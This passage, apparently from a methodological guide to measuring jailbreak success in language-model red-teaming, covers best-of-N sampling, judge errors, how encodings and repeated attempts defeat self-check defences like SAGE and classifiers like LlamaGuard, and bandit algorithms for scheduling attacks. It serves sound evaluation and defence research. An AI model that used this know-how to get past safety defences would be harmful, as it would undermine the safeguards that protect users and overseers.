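Randomness can also create false alarms. Suppose that in the six-ordering test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, order had no effect, but each new response differed from the original 5% of the time by chance. About 26% of questions would still count as order-sensitive. Asking the question six more times in its original order would show how many failures to expect from randomness alone.

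### Repeating a test or trying something new

A tester with a fixed number of calls can repeat the same prompt or try different requests and stacks. New requests give a better estimate of the average success rate, if enough are available. Suppose a stack never works on half the requests and works 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 10%. One draw on each of 520 requests gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Ten draws on each of 52 requests use the same number of calls but give a standard error of 1.9 points, because a smaller sample of requests is more likely to contain too many easy or difficult ones.

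Experiments on ordinary benchmarks support this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, to compare asking each question three times with adding new questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. Repeating questions produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so asking the same ones again added little information.

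New requests help less if they closely resemble the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied maths problems generated from templates and recommends widening confidence intervals by a factor of

√[1 + (V − 1)ρ]

where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.74, doubling the problems per template from 5 to 10 would reduce the standard error by only about 2%. The same problem affects AdvBench, which contains so many near-duplicates that Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests. If its 520 requests fell into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the usual interval would be only about half as wide as it should be.

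Some repeats are still useful because they show how random the results are. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs, then uses disagreements between repeats to estimate the error. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction was 30.6%.

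Testing a pair in different stacks also makes it easier to find a failure. Suppose a pair works 20% of the time in half of the stacks that contain it and never in the others. Ten draws from one randomly chosen stack would reveal the failure 45% of the time, while one draw from each of ten independently chosen stacks would reveal it 65% of the time. After a success, though, the tester has to repeat that exact stack to measure how often it works.

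### Success within N attempts

Repeats are also necessary when the tester wants to know how many requests an attacker could eventually break. Suppose two targets each have an average attack success rate of 0.5%, so a tester who tries each request once can't tell them apart. The first target always answers one request in 200 and never answers the others. The second has a 0.5% chance of answering any request on each attempt. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker would break 0.5% of requests on the first target and 39% on the second.

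Success within N attempts is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each N. Suppose M stored draws for a request contain k successes. To calculate the chance that N of those draws would include a success:

1. Count the ways to choose N draws from all M, which is C(M, N).
2. Count the ways to choose N draws from the M − k failures, which is C(M − k, N).
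3. Divide the second number by the first to get the chance that all N fail, and subtract the result from 1.

success within N attempts = 1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)

With 100 stored draws, two successes and N = 10, this is

1 − C(98, 10) ÷ C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99) = 19%

The tester does this for each request and averages the results. Putting the observed 2% into the earlier formula gives a slightly lower figure, 18%. That shortcut underestimates on average, whereas the counting formula is unbiased if the draws are independent. However, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the counting formula requires at least N draws per request. When N = M, it only records whether any draw succeeded, so a single misjudged response can change the result for that request from 0% to 100%.

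Two rates with different values of N measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. The ranking of attacks can also change with N. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fictional framing with a rewording method on the open model Vicuna. When the framing had one attempt and the rewording method had up to 25, the rewording method led by 64% to 32%. With at most five responses each, the framing led by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

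### Predicting thousands of attempts

Best-of-N sampling attacks a model through repeated attempts at the same request. In the version that Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in 2024, a program randomly changes a prompt's letters and capitalisation, sends each version to the target, and counts the attack as successful if any version works. They found that the success rate rose with N, the number of attempts, along a fairly regular curve, which suggested that testers could predict the result of thousands of attempts from a much smaller sample.

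Using each request's observed success rate to predict the results of more attempts assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. If its true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all of 100 attempts fail, but less than a 1% chance that all of 1,000 fail.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how success rates vary across all requests. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, determines how quickly the share of unbroken requests shrinks as attempts increase. If S₁₀₀ is the measured success within 100 attempts, the prediction for 1,000 is

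S₁₀₀₀ ≈ 1 − (1 − S₁₀₀) × (100 ÷ 1,000)^α

For example, if S₁₀₀ is 60% and α is 0.4, the prediction is 84%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 draws per request, it predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was about 6 points. They also found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes succeeded less often than another attack at low N but overtook it at N = 15.

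Kazdan and colleagues use a similar model and concentrate the draws on the hardest requests, since whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time matters little at large N. They warn against extending a straight line through the measured points on a logarithmic graph. All the points come from the same draws, so their errors are correlated, and the pattern at small N may not continue.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the usual power law does not continue to hold. Under that law, every tenfold increase in attempts eventually divides the number of unbroken requests by the same factor, but in his data the factor kept growing. He replaced the beta distribution with a five-parameter model, fitted it on up to 100 prompt variants per request, and predicted the results for 10,000. On two Qwen models, his estimates of the unbroken share were typically wrong by a factor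 of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the model that Feng and colleagues use.

He also shows how a small test set can distort the curve, because after enough attempts only the hardest request remains unbroken and the end of the curve describes that one request. His main experiments perturbed the AI model's internal representation of the prompt, though he also tested character changes. He doesn't expect the statistical model to fit attacks that revise each prompt in response to the last answer.

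These methods can also fail if the test requests don't resemble the ones the model will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts rare failures at the scale of a full deployment. Its method relies on past queries being representative of future ones, but there are no past queries that use a stack of transformations nobody has thought of.

### How judge errors accumulate

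Timm and colleagues used a judge with a 2.3% false-positive rate. If its errors were independent, 90% of requests would appear broken after 100 attempts each, even against a perfectly safe target. Real errors tend to recur on the same requests, which would lower that figure, but it could still be very large.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human checks of responses that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the most successful of several attacks before correction for false positives and the least successful afterwards. On balanced samples of these responses, other judges did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers left out ordinary refusals because they are usually easy to recognise, so the result doesn't show that judges are equally poor on those.

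The correction multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. This lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses. If 30% of flags are correct and their errors are independent, a request with five flagged responses has an 83% chance that at least one is truly harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

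The same experiment can give very different success rates under different judges. When Nguyen and colleagues tested plain requests, success within 100 attempts was 100% under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under the strictest judge. The gap was wider for translation into rare languages, with 96.0% under the phrase check and 2.7% under the strictest judge. Among 50 of the responses from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English. In Biroli's audit of one Qwen model, people agreed with only 14% of one judge's flags but 79% of another's.

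### An encoding against a self-check

Bugnot and colleagues tested their pairs on models without extra defences. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how defences change the effect of repetition. Their main defence, SAGE, prompts the target to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. They compared random character changes with an encoding that presents the request as a programming task, using 100 HarmBench requests and 100 draws per request in every condition.

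The table shows the percentage of requests broken with SAGE in place. For the single attempt, it is the average success rate per draw.

| Target | Encoding, 1 attempt | Character changes, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 3 | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

The strict column counts a request only if at least one response gave specific, usable help. Some of the other successes did little more than restate the task. For Gemma, the 95% interval for the strict count runs from 0 to 3, so it may have given no usable help at all. The two zeros for character changes are compatible with true values up to 3.6%. (The earlier table gives 3.0% for 100 failures because its bound puts the whole 5% on one side.)

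Zhang and colleagues emphasise that combining the encoding with 100 attempts broke 9, 12 and 68 times as many requests as the sum of the two parts used separately. For Llama, that sum is 4.7 + 3.0 = 7.7%. The sum is a poor baseline because the encoding had one attempt when used alone and 100 in the combination.

Repeated attempts raise any nonzero success rate. If every request had Gemma's single-attempt rate of 0.22%, 100 attempts would break about 20% of requests, more than the 15% measured, so no special interaction is needed to explain the 68-fold increase. The ratio of the 100-attempt rate to the single-attempt rate is also highest where the encoding is weakest. That ratio can be at most 100, but success can't exceed 100%, so Llama's 4.7% could grow at most 21-fold.

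The comparison is fairer when the plain request is also sent 100 times, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues ran this control on Llama and succeeded on 7 requests. The encoding raised success within 100 attempts from 7 to 67 requests, a gain of 60 percentage points (95% interval 49 to 70). This is strong evidence that the encoding weakens SAGE, but it is the effect of one transformation at a fixed number of attempts, so it doesn't show synergy between two transformations.

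The original comparison exposes a gap in how people test defences. Researchers usually try encodings once and character changes many times, as Zhang and colleagues note, and SAGE would have passed both tests.

### Why a classifier fails differently

On Llama, Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the encoding from the effect of changing the prompt between attempts. They repeated the experiment with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that reads each prompt and blocks those it considers harmful. These are the numbers of requests broken, out of 100, within 100 attempts:

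| Prompt | Across attempts | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character changes | varied | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Reworded | varied | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Encoded | same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Reworded, then encoded | varied | 99 | 74 | 57 |

With SAGE, varying the encoded prompt added 7 requests, and the interval of −2 to 16 includes zero. With the classifier, the same variation added 44 (34 to 54). Encoding the reworded prompts added 5 (−8 to 17).

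The classifier column allows a proper test of interaction between rewording and encoding, because all four cells had 100 attempts. The additive prediction for the two combined is 52 + 13 − 5 = 60 requests, and the measured number is 57, so they show no sign of synergy against this classifier. The same calculation can't be done for SAGE, which is missing a cell, and without a defence the prediction exceeds 100.

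A deterministic classifier gives the same prompt the same verdict every time, so an attacker whose prompt is blocked must change the wording to have another chance of getting past it. SAGE's assessment is part of the target's randomly sampled response, so an identical prompt can get a different verdict when repeated.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which asks a separate model with a fixed temperature of zero whether the request is harmful. The table gives the number of requests that the encoding broke within 100 attempts, first at temperature 1 and then at 0:

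| Target | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

SAGE's starting figures on the three smaller models are lower than before because the tests were rerun with a corrected encoding. On those models, removing randomness reduced SAGE's losses by a much larger proportion than SelfDefend's. On the 70B model, the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend making the safety decision in a separate, deterministic call, but they didn't measure the extra cost or how many harmless requests such a system would refuse.

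Average success rates can hide this weakness. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet within 100 attempts, SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The percentages imply roughly 20 successful attempts against SAGE and 440 against the classifier, so a developer who looked only at the average would think SAGE was about twenty times safer.

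These results also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini with a written rubric and compared it with a guard classifier on 310,000 responses. The two agreed on 87.6% of them, but most responses were easy failures, which made agreement more likely. Switching judges changed the results for the encoding against SAGE by up to 10 requests but didn't remove the effect. People had checked the main judge on only 100 responses, none of them from a repeated-sampling attack.

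### Checking that the attempts really differ

The formula for success within N attempts assumes that the stored draws are separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs were not, because the encoding always produced the same prompt and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. A hundred draws were practically one attempt copied a hundred times, though each response looked normal on its own. The researchers raised the temperature and repeated all the tests.

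As a simple check, they now recommend counting the distinct responses for each request, taking the median across requests, and dividing it by the number of draws. In their main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value should prompt an investigation but doesn't always mean something is wrong, because a classifier that blocks a prompt may return the same standard refusal every time.

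A high value doesn't guarantee useful variety either. Rewording and random character changes produced the same median number of distinct prompts, but compared with the character changes, rewording got past one classifier on 26 fewer requests and past another on 33 more. The result depends on whether the changes affect something the defence responds to, which the tester usually can't know in advance.

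When running a covering array against a target with unknown defences, it is therefore safer to use repeated attempts both to try new versions of a prompt and to sample each version several times. Repeating only one version could miss a classifier's weakness, while sampling each version only once could make a lucky response hard to tell from a reliable prompt. A single pass through the array may find neither the weakness nor a reliable prompt. Against SAGE on Gemma, for example, one attempt with the encoding on each of the 100 requests would have had only about a 20% chance of producing any success.

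## Spending a limited budget: fixed samples, random search and adaptive search

Repeating an attempt uses money that could be spent on new requests or new stacks. A tester can fix the whole set of tests in advance, draw stacks at random, or use early results to decide what to try next. This last approach, adaptive search, usually finds successful attacks fastest, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

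### What a test costs

The total cost of a test is

cost = stacks × requests × repeats × (transformation + target + judge cost) + cost of choosing the tests

The costs in brackets are per attempt. If the tester saves a transformed prompt and resends it, the transformation cost applies only once for that prompt.

Calls to the target can be a small share of all model calls. The 16 stacks in the array for the five-slot library contain 48 transformations, of which 12 are encodings that a program can apply without a model call. Suppose a language model writes the other 36, and the judge gives separate verdicts on safety and intent, as in the study by Bugnot and colleagues. Each request then takes 84 calls, with 36 for the transformations, 16 to the target and 32 to the judge. For 520 requests, the total is 43,680 calls. If translation always comes first, the tester can reuse each translated request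 in four stacks and save nine calls per request, but a bad translation then spoils all four stacks.

Choosing tests with a small covering array takes seconds of computing, but having a language model rank the attacks can take thousands of tokens per request. Hong and colleagues treat limits on queries, tokens, time and money as part of the threat model. A success rate means little unless these limits are reported, because a larger budget allows more attempts.

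### What the same budget returns

Suppose stacks that contain both a story and an expert persona work 60% of the time, and all other stacks in the five-slot library work 2% of the time. The tester has a budget of about 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that the adaptive search settles on a stack with both the story and the expert persona after 100 attempts.

| Method | Expected successes | Raw success rate |
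|---|---|---|
| A random stack for each attempt | 84 | 8.4% |
| The 16-test array on 62 requests | 56 | 5.6% |
| Adaptive search | about 550 | 55% |

The true average over all 432 stacks is 8.4%, so only the random sample estimates it correctly. The array's figure is too low because the failing pair occurs in one of its 16 tests but in one of every nine possible stacks. But the array runs each of its stacks on the same 62 requests, so differences between stacks can't be due to some getting easier requests. About two-thirds of its successes come from test 5, so the tester knows to examine that stack.

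With this budget, random stacks would almost certainly cover every pair in the library too. The array therefore has a coverage advantage only when there are few distinct stacks or very large slots, such as the carriers and changes in the library of Timm and colleagues.

Adaptive search produces about ten times as many successes as the array, but most of them come from one stack, and the search makes only 100 attempts on the rest of the library.

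### Thompson sampling step by step

Most adaptive methods in this area are bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines has to divide the plays between machines that have paid well and others that might pay better. For a tester, each attack is a machine and each success is a payout.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one of the simplest of these algorithms. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the version for results that are either successes or failures:

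1. Give each attack a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which represents what the tester knows about its success rate. An untried attack starts at Beta(1, 1), where every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.
2. Draw one random number from each attack's distribution.
3. Try the attack with the highest number.
4. After a success, add 1 to that attack's α. After a failure, add 1 to its β. Then return to step 2.

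Here is an example with three attacks:

| Attack | Results so far | Distribution | Average | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 successes, 2 failures | Beta(4, 3) | 57% | 53% |
| B | 1 success, 4 failures | Beta(2, 5) | 29% | 6% |
| C | none | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 41% |

Suppose the random numbers are 0.48 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.71 for C. The tester tries C, and it fails. C's distribution becomes Beta(1, 2), with an average of 33%, and its chance of being tried next falls from 41% to 20%.

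A rule that always chose the highest average would have picked A and might never have tried C. Thompson sampling tries an attack only while that attack still has a reasonable chance of being the best. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), three options have about an 82%, 0% and 18% chance of being the best.

### When there are thousands of stacks

A bandit needs several attempts per option before it learns much. If every stack in the five-slot library is a separate option, 1,000 attempts allow little more than two each. If the options are the 11,880 ordered stacks of four from the library of twelve, most would get no attempts. The algorithm also wastes information, because a success with a stack that contains a story and an expert persona doesn't change its estimate for any other stack with the same pair.

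Web designers face the same problem when they test page layouts built from interchangeable parts. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (2018) compares a bandit that treats each layout as a separate option with models that share information between layouts. The fuller model estimates effects for each piece of content and for interactions between pieces. For the five-slot library, a model with all pairwise interactions would have the 70 unknowns counted earlier instead of 432 separate success rates. Every attempt with a story would then improve the predictions for all stacks that include one.

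The algorithm then uses hill climbing to search for the stack with the best prediction. It starts with a random stack, then repeatedly picks a slot and switches it to the level with the best prediction. Starting again from several random stacks reduces the risk of getting stuck on a mediocre one. The search uses only the model's predictions, so it needs no calls to the target.

This saves attempts only if the shared model is roughly right. Chowdhury and colleagues found a large three-way interaction among the parts of their role-play prompts, which a model with only single and pairwise effects leaves out. A tester using such a model should check some of its predictions on deeper stacks and include order if it matters.

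### Thirty attacks and five attempts

A study from October 2026, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), measures how much adaptive choice helps when attempts are scarce. The researchers used a fixed library of 30 published attacks, treated as separate options. They allowed five attempts per request and stopped at the first success. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, and the 100 requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They also tested GPT-5.2 with each of three defences:

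- **Backtranslation** infers from the model's response what the prompt was really asking for.
- **SmoothLLM** runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results.
- **LlamaGuard** is a classifier that blocks inputs or outputs it considers harmful.

They compared four ways to order the attacks. The historical ranking starts with the attacks that worked best on 50 other requests. With guidance, GPT-4o ranks the attacks for each request, using the history and descriptions of the attacks and the target. With feedback, Thompson sampling starts from the history and learns from each completed request. The fourth method combines guidance and feedback. These are the percentages of requests broken within five attempts on GPT-5.2:

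| Defence | Historical ranking | Guidance | Feedback | Guidance and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 79 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Backtranslation | 62 | 67 | 62.2 | 67 |
| SmoothLLM | 51 | 54 | 54.8 | 55 |
| LlamaGuard | 19 | 28 | 25.4 | 34.6 |

Without a defence, the historical ranking of attacks was a good guide, and the other methods barely improved on it. The ranking was much less useful against LlamaGuard, where its top attack fell out of the top ten and its seventh became the best. Attacks tried in the historical order succeeded on 19 requests within three attempts and on no more in the fourth or fifth.

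With only 100 requests, most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The gain from 19% to 34.6% is harder to attribute to chance, because its 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 28 points if the two figures are treated as independent samples. Even the best method tried at most five of the 30 attacks on each request, so the results don't show how many of the remaining requests the untried attacks would have succeeded on.

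Adaptive choice can also reduce success when the history is reliable. On DeepSeek, the historical ranking succeeded on the first attempt for 92% of requests, compared with 86.2% for Thompson sampling. On Gemma, the figures were 59% and 49.8%. Thompson sampling used some first attempts on attacks that turned out to be worse.

The settings determine how quickly the history loses its influence. An attack with a historical success rate of p starts at

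Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1)

A rate of 60% gives Beta(4, 3), the same as attack A in the example above. A record from 50 requests therefore counts as only five attempts, so a few new failures can outweigh it.

The combined method changes its rankings much more slowly. It gives 30 points to the attack that GPT-4o ranks first, 29 to the second, and so on, then adds

log[(1 + successes) ÷ (1 + failures)]

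With a natural logarithm, an attack that has failed 19 times and never succeeded loses only three points, or about three places, so the order still depends mostly on GPT-4o's ranking.

### What the selector costs

Asking GPT-4o to rank 30 attacks for every request takes many tokens. The table shows the average number of tokens per request on GPT-5.2. The first three columns give the tokens used to run the attacks, and the last gives the tokens GPT-4o used as the selector in the combined method.

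| Defence | Historical ranking | Feedback | Guidance and feedback | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,535 | 2,426 | 2,446 | 11,885 |
| Backtranslation | 4,290 | 4,341 | 2,715 | 9,338 |
| SmoothLLM | 4,563 | 3,987 | 5,001 | 11,121 |
| LlamaGuard | 13,321 | 11,557 | 10,731 | 11,817 |

Without a defence, the combined method used 14,331 tokens in total, about four times as many as the historical ranking. However, 89–91% of the selector's input tokens came from a cache because most of its prompt is the same for every request, and providers usually charge less for cached tokens.

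Suppose a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, all selector tokens are input, and both models have the same token prices. The 11,885 selector tokens would cost as much as about 2,300 ordinary ones. Without a defence, the combined method would cost about a third more than the historical ranking and break 2.8 more requests per 100. Behind LlamaGuard, it would cost slightly less, because succeeding earlier saves attack tokens, and would break 15.6 more requests per 100. The selector is therefore better value when the tester has reason to doubt the historical ranking.

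Thompson sampling, which needs no selector, matched the historical ranking's success with 31% fewer attack tokens when there was no defence. With LlamaGuard in place, it used 13% fewer tokens and succeeded on more requests. It is therefore a sensible default for a tester who wants to avoid the overhead of a selector.

### Starting without a history

A new library or target may have no useful history. The researchers repeated the tests on the undefended models without the historical success rates, which left the historical ranking as a random order. These are the percentages broken within five attempts:

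| Method | DeepSeek | Gemma | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83 | 74 | 19 |
| Guidance | 96 | 82 | 55 |
| Feedback | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| Guidance and feedback | 97 | 82 | 61 |

(It is a coincidence that the random order on undefended GPT-5.2 and the historical ranking behind LlamaGuard both reached 19%.)

On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt for 43.2% of requests with a history and 40% without one, compared with 5% for a random order. Learning during the test therefore made up for most of the missing history on first attempts, but the success rate within five attempts was still 13.6 points lower without a history.

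The order in which requests arrive also affects what an adaptive method learns. Across five different orders, with the history included, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target and defence, while the combined method's varied by at most 2 points. The three-point lead of feedback alone on GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence that it was the better method.

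### Seventy jailbreaks on open models

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) gave bandit algorithms more options and many more attempts to learn from. It tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. In the exploration phase, the algorithm tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 requests. Trying all 70 on each request would have taken 632,520 attempts per target model. The algorithm then applied what it had learned to 1,239 new requests.

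With one attempt per test request, Thompson sampling's average success rate was 37 percentage points higher than choosing jailbreaks uniformly at random. With five different jailbreaks per request, the best average success rate was 97%. The requests were fairly easy, since 44% succeeded without any jailbreak.

The algorithms were most useful on targets with unusual weaknesses. One of the best jailbreaks on average worked on only 6% of requests against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling found better choices for that model and reached 49%.

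Uniform random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though. A tester could instead run all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests, which uses almost the same exploration budget, and keep the best one. Shukla and colleagues searched for an order of requests that would mislead this rule, and found one in which it chose a jailbreak that later worked only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. With 129 requests drawn at random, each measured success rate would have a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points, so the rule would usually pick a jailbreak close to the best, and it's unclear how much better a bandit would do.

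Without the exploration phase, the success of the algorithms that see only one result per request dropped sharply. With 1,239 test requests, each jailbreak can be tried only about 18 times. A tester can sometimes explore on a cheaper model instead. Choices learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 worked 87% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version, 2 percentage points less than choices learned on the larger model. But choices learned on a small Llama model worked only 21% of the time on Grok.

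### Ten attack styles

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit algorithm to choose among ten attack styles, such as slang, role-play and historical scenarios. It trained a separate attacker model for each style and compared two selection rules. The ε-greedy rule 90% of the time picks the style with the highest success rate so far, and otherwise picks a random one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each style's success rate and picks the style with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a style is tried more often.

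The main baseline, Atoxia, trains an attacker in advance and doesn't adapt to the target during testing. On GPT-4o, Atoxia succeeded on 48.2% of requests with one attempt, compared with 29.8% for UCB. Within ten attempts, UCB succeeded on 93.3% and Atoxia on 82.4%. Exploration uses up attempts, so an adaptive method can do worse than a non-adaptive one when the budget is very small.

That comparison doesn't show whether the bandit or the trained attackers deserve the credit. A smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B separated the two, with one attempt per request:

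| Attacker | Styles chosen at random | Styles chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12.4 points without training but only 2.9 with it. The test set had 104 requests, so 2.9 points is a difference of three requests, which could easily be chance. The judge in these tests also checked only for refusal phrases, which can greatly overstate success.

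### Building new stacks in 2024

Doumbouya and colleagues had already used a bandit to search for new stacks instead of choosing from a fixed list. In each round, they gave a language model 15 example stacks, had it generate 20 new ones, and tested each new stack on five requests. The bandit selected the examples, favouring those that had worked, whereas the baseline selected them at random.

On GPT-4o, the best bandit method outperformed the baseline, and the top 20 stacks it found averaged more than 80% by the tenth round, after at most 1,000 attempts. On Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, reaching that level took more than 60 rounds.

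Five requests per stack is very few, as the researchers acknowledge, and choosing the top 20 exaggerates the result. If all 200 proposals from ten rounds had a true success rate of 40%, about 17 would succeed on at least four of their five requests by chance, and the top 20 would average about 79%. The search did find strong stacks, however. When the researchers retested the leading ones on 50 requests, the best on GPT-4o succeeded on 94% of them, 50 points above the best existing attack they tried.

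The retests on Anthropic's models were less informative because Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful outputs and added safety filters to the researchers' account. The later success rates therefore apply to the models with those filters in place. This can happen in any long test of a commercial model, but it is especially a problem for adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose new tests.

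### Why the recorded rates are wrong

The raw success rate of an adaptive search mostly reflects the stacks it tried most often. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains why the recorded rate for an individual stack also tends to be too low. If a stack succeeds unusually often at first by chance, it gets more attempts, which bring its rate back towards the true value. If it fails unusually often at first, it gets few or no further attempts, so its recorded rate stays too low.

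Suppose a stack has a true success rate of 30%. The tester tries it twice, drops it if both attempts fail, and otherwise makes eight more attempts. The tester will drop it 49% of the time and record a rate of 0%. Averaged over all outcomes, the recorded rate is 18%. The stacks at the top of the results table will tend to look better than they are, because the tester chose them for their high rates.

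Much milder adaptation also causes bias. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulated two equally good options. They divided the first half of the trials evenly, then gave 90% of the second half to whichever option was ahead. The average result for each option was too low.

This bias shrinks very slowly as the number of attempts grows. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculated its size for UCB and related rules in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*. With the standard UCB rule and T total attempts, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(log T) for every option except a unique best one. Going from a thousand attempts to a million would reduce it by only about 29%. If several stacks are tied for the highest success rate, a one-sided test would too often conclude that one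 of them is below a given safety limit.

Stopping at the first success creates another bias, because later attacks run only on requests that earlier ones failed to break. Suppose two attacks work on the same half of the requests and never on the rest. If one always runs first, it will score 50% and the other 0%. The methods in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* stop this way, so their feedback can understate the effectiveness of an attack that usually runs second.

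Adaptive data can also make longer stacks of transformations look more effective than they are. In the experiments by Doumbouya and colleagues, stacks with more transformations generally had higher success rates. But the language model built its proposals from examples that had already worked, so the longer stacks may have succeeded because of those examples rather than their length. A fair test of length would add transformations to stacks chosen without regard to their results.

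### Why silence is not coverage

An adaptive search may report no successes with a transformation because it stopped using that transformation. On GPT-4o, the ε-greedy rule that Ziakas and colleagues tested used uncommon dialects in only 0.2% of attempts, which is at most two attempts across 104 requests with up to ten attempts each. UCB used these dialects in 8.7% of its attempts on the same model.

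The two rules also favoured different styles. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy chose slang most often, in 45.8% of attempts, but UCB chose it in only 7.3% and favoured historical scenarios. Ziakas and colleagues suggest using these frequencies to diagnose a model's weaknesses. This difference shows that the frequencies depend heavily on the selection rule and perhaps on early luck. A table of attempts and successes for each style would be more useful for diagnosis because it would show which styles the search barely tested.

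### Making adaptive results usable

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample. The tester draws the sample's stacks and requests before the search begins and runs all of them, whatever the search finds. With a thousand such attempts, the tester can estimate the average success rate to within about 3 percentage points. The search can use results from the sample as long as it doesn't influence which tests the sample includes.

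Another option is to record the probability with which the algorithm chose each stack and correct for it afterwards. Suppose attack A works 60% of the time and attack B 10%, and the tester wants the average with equal weight on each, which is 35%. The search chooses A with a probability of 90%. In 100 attempts, A might succeed 54 times out of 90 and B once out of 10, for a raw rate of 55%. To correct this, the tester multiplies each success by the desired share of that attack divided by the probability of choosing it:

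(54 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 100 = 35%

The correction removes the bias, but it gives rarely chosen options a large influence on the estimate. B's single success contributes 5 of the 35 percentage points, so one more success or one fewer would change the estimate to 40% or 30%. Hadad and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to periods in which the selection probability was very low. Their method gives valid confidence intervals in large samples if the probabilities are known and every option keeps getting enough attempts. No correction can recover the success rate of a stack that the search abandoned after a few attempts.

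Thompson sampling suits this method because its choices are random. The tester can estimate the probability of each choice before each attempt by repeating the random draws many times. UCB and the historical ranking always make the same choice from the same data, so this kind of weighting doesn't work for them. Wang and colleagues point this out for UCB-type rules.

A tester can also set a minimum amount of exploration. If 10% of attempts go to stacks drawn uniformly from the 432 in the five-slot library, every stack has at least a 1 in 4,320 chance of selection on each attempt. In the corrected average over all stacks, a single success then counts at most ten times as much as it would under uniform sampling. This produces fewer successes, because some attempts go to stacks that the algorithm predicts will fail.

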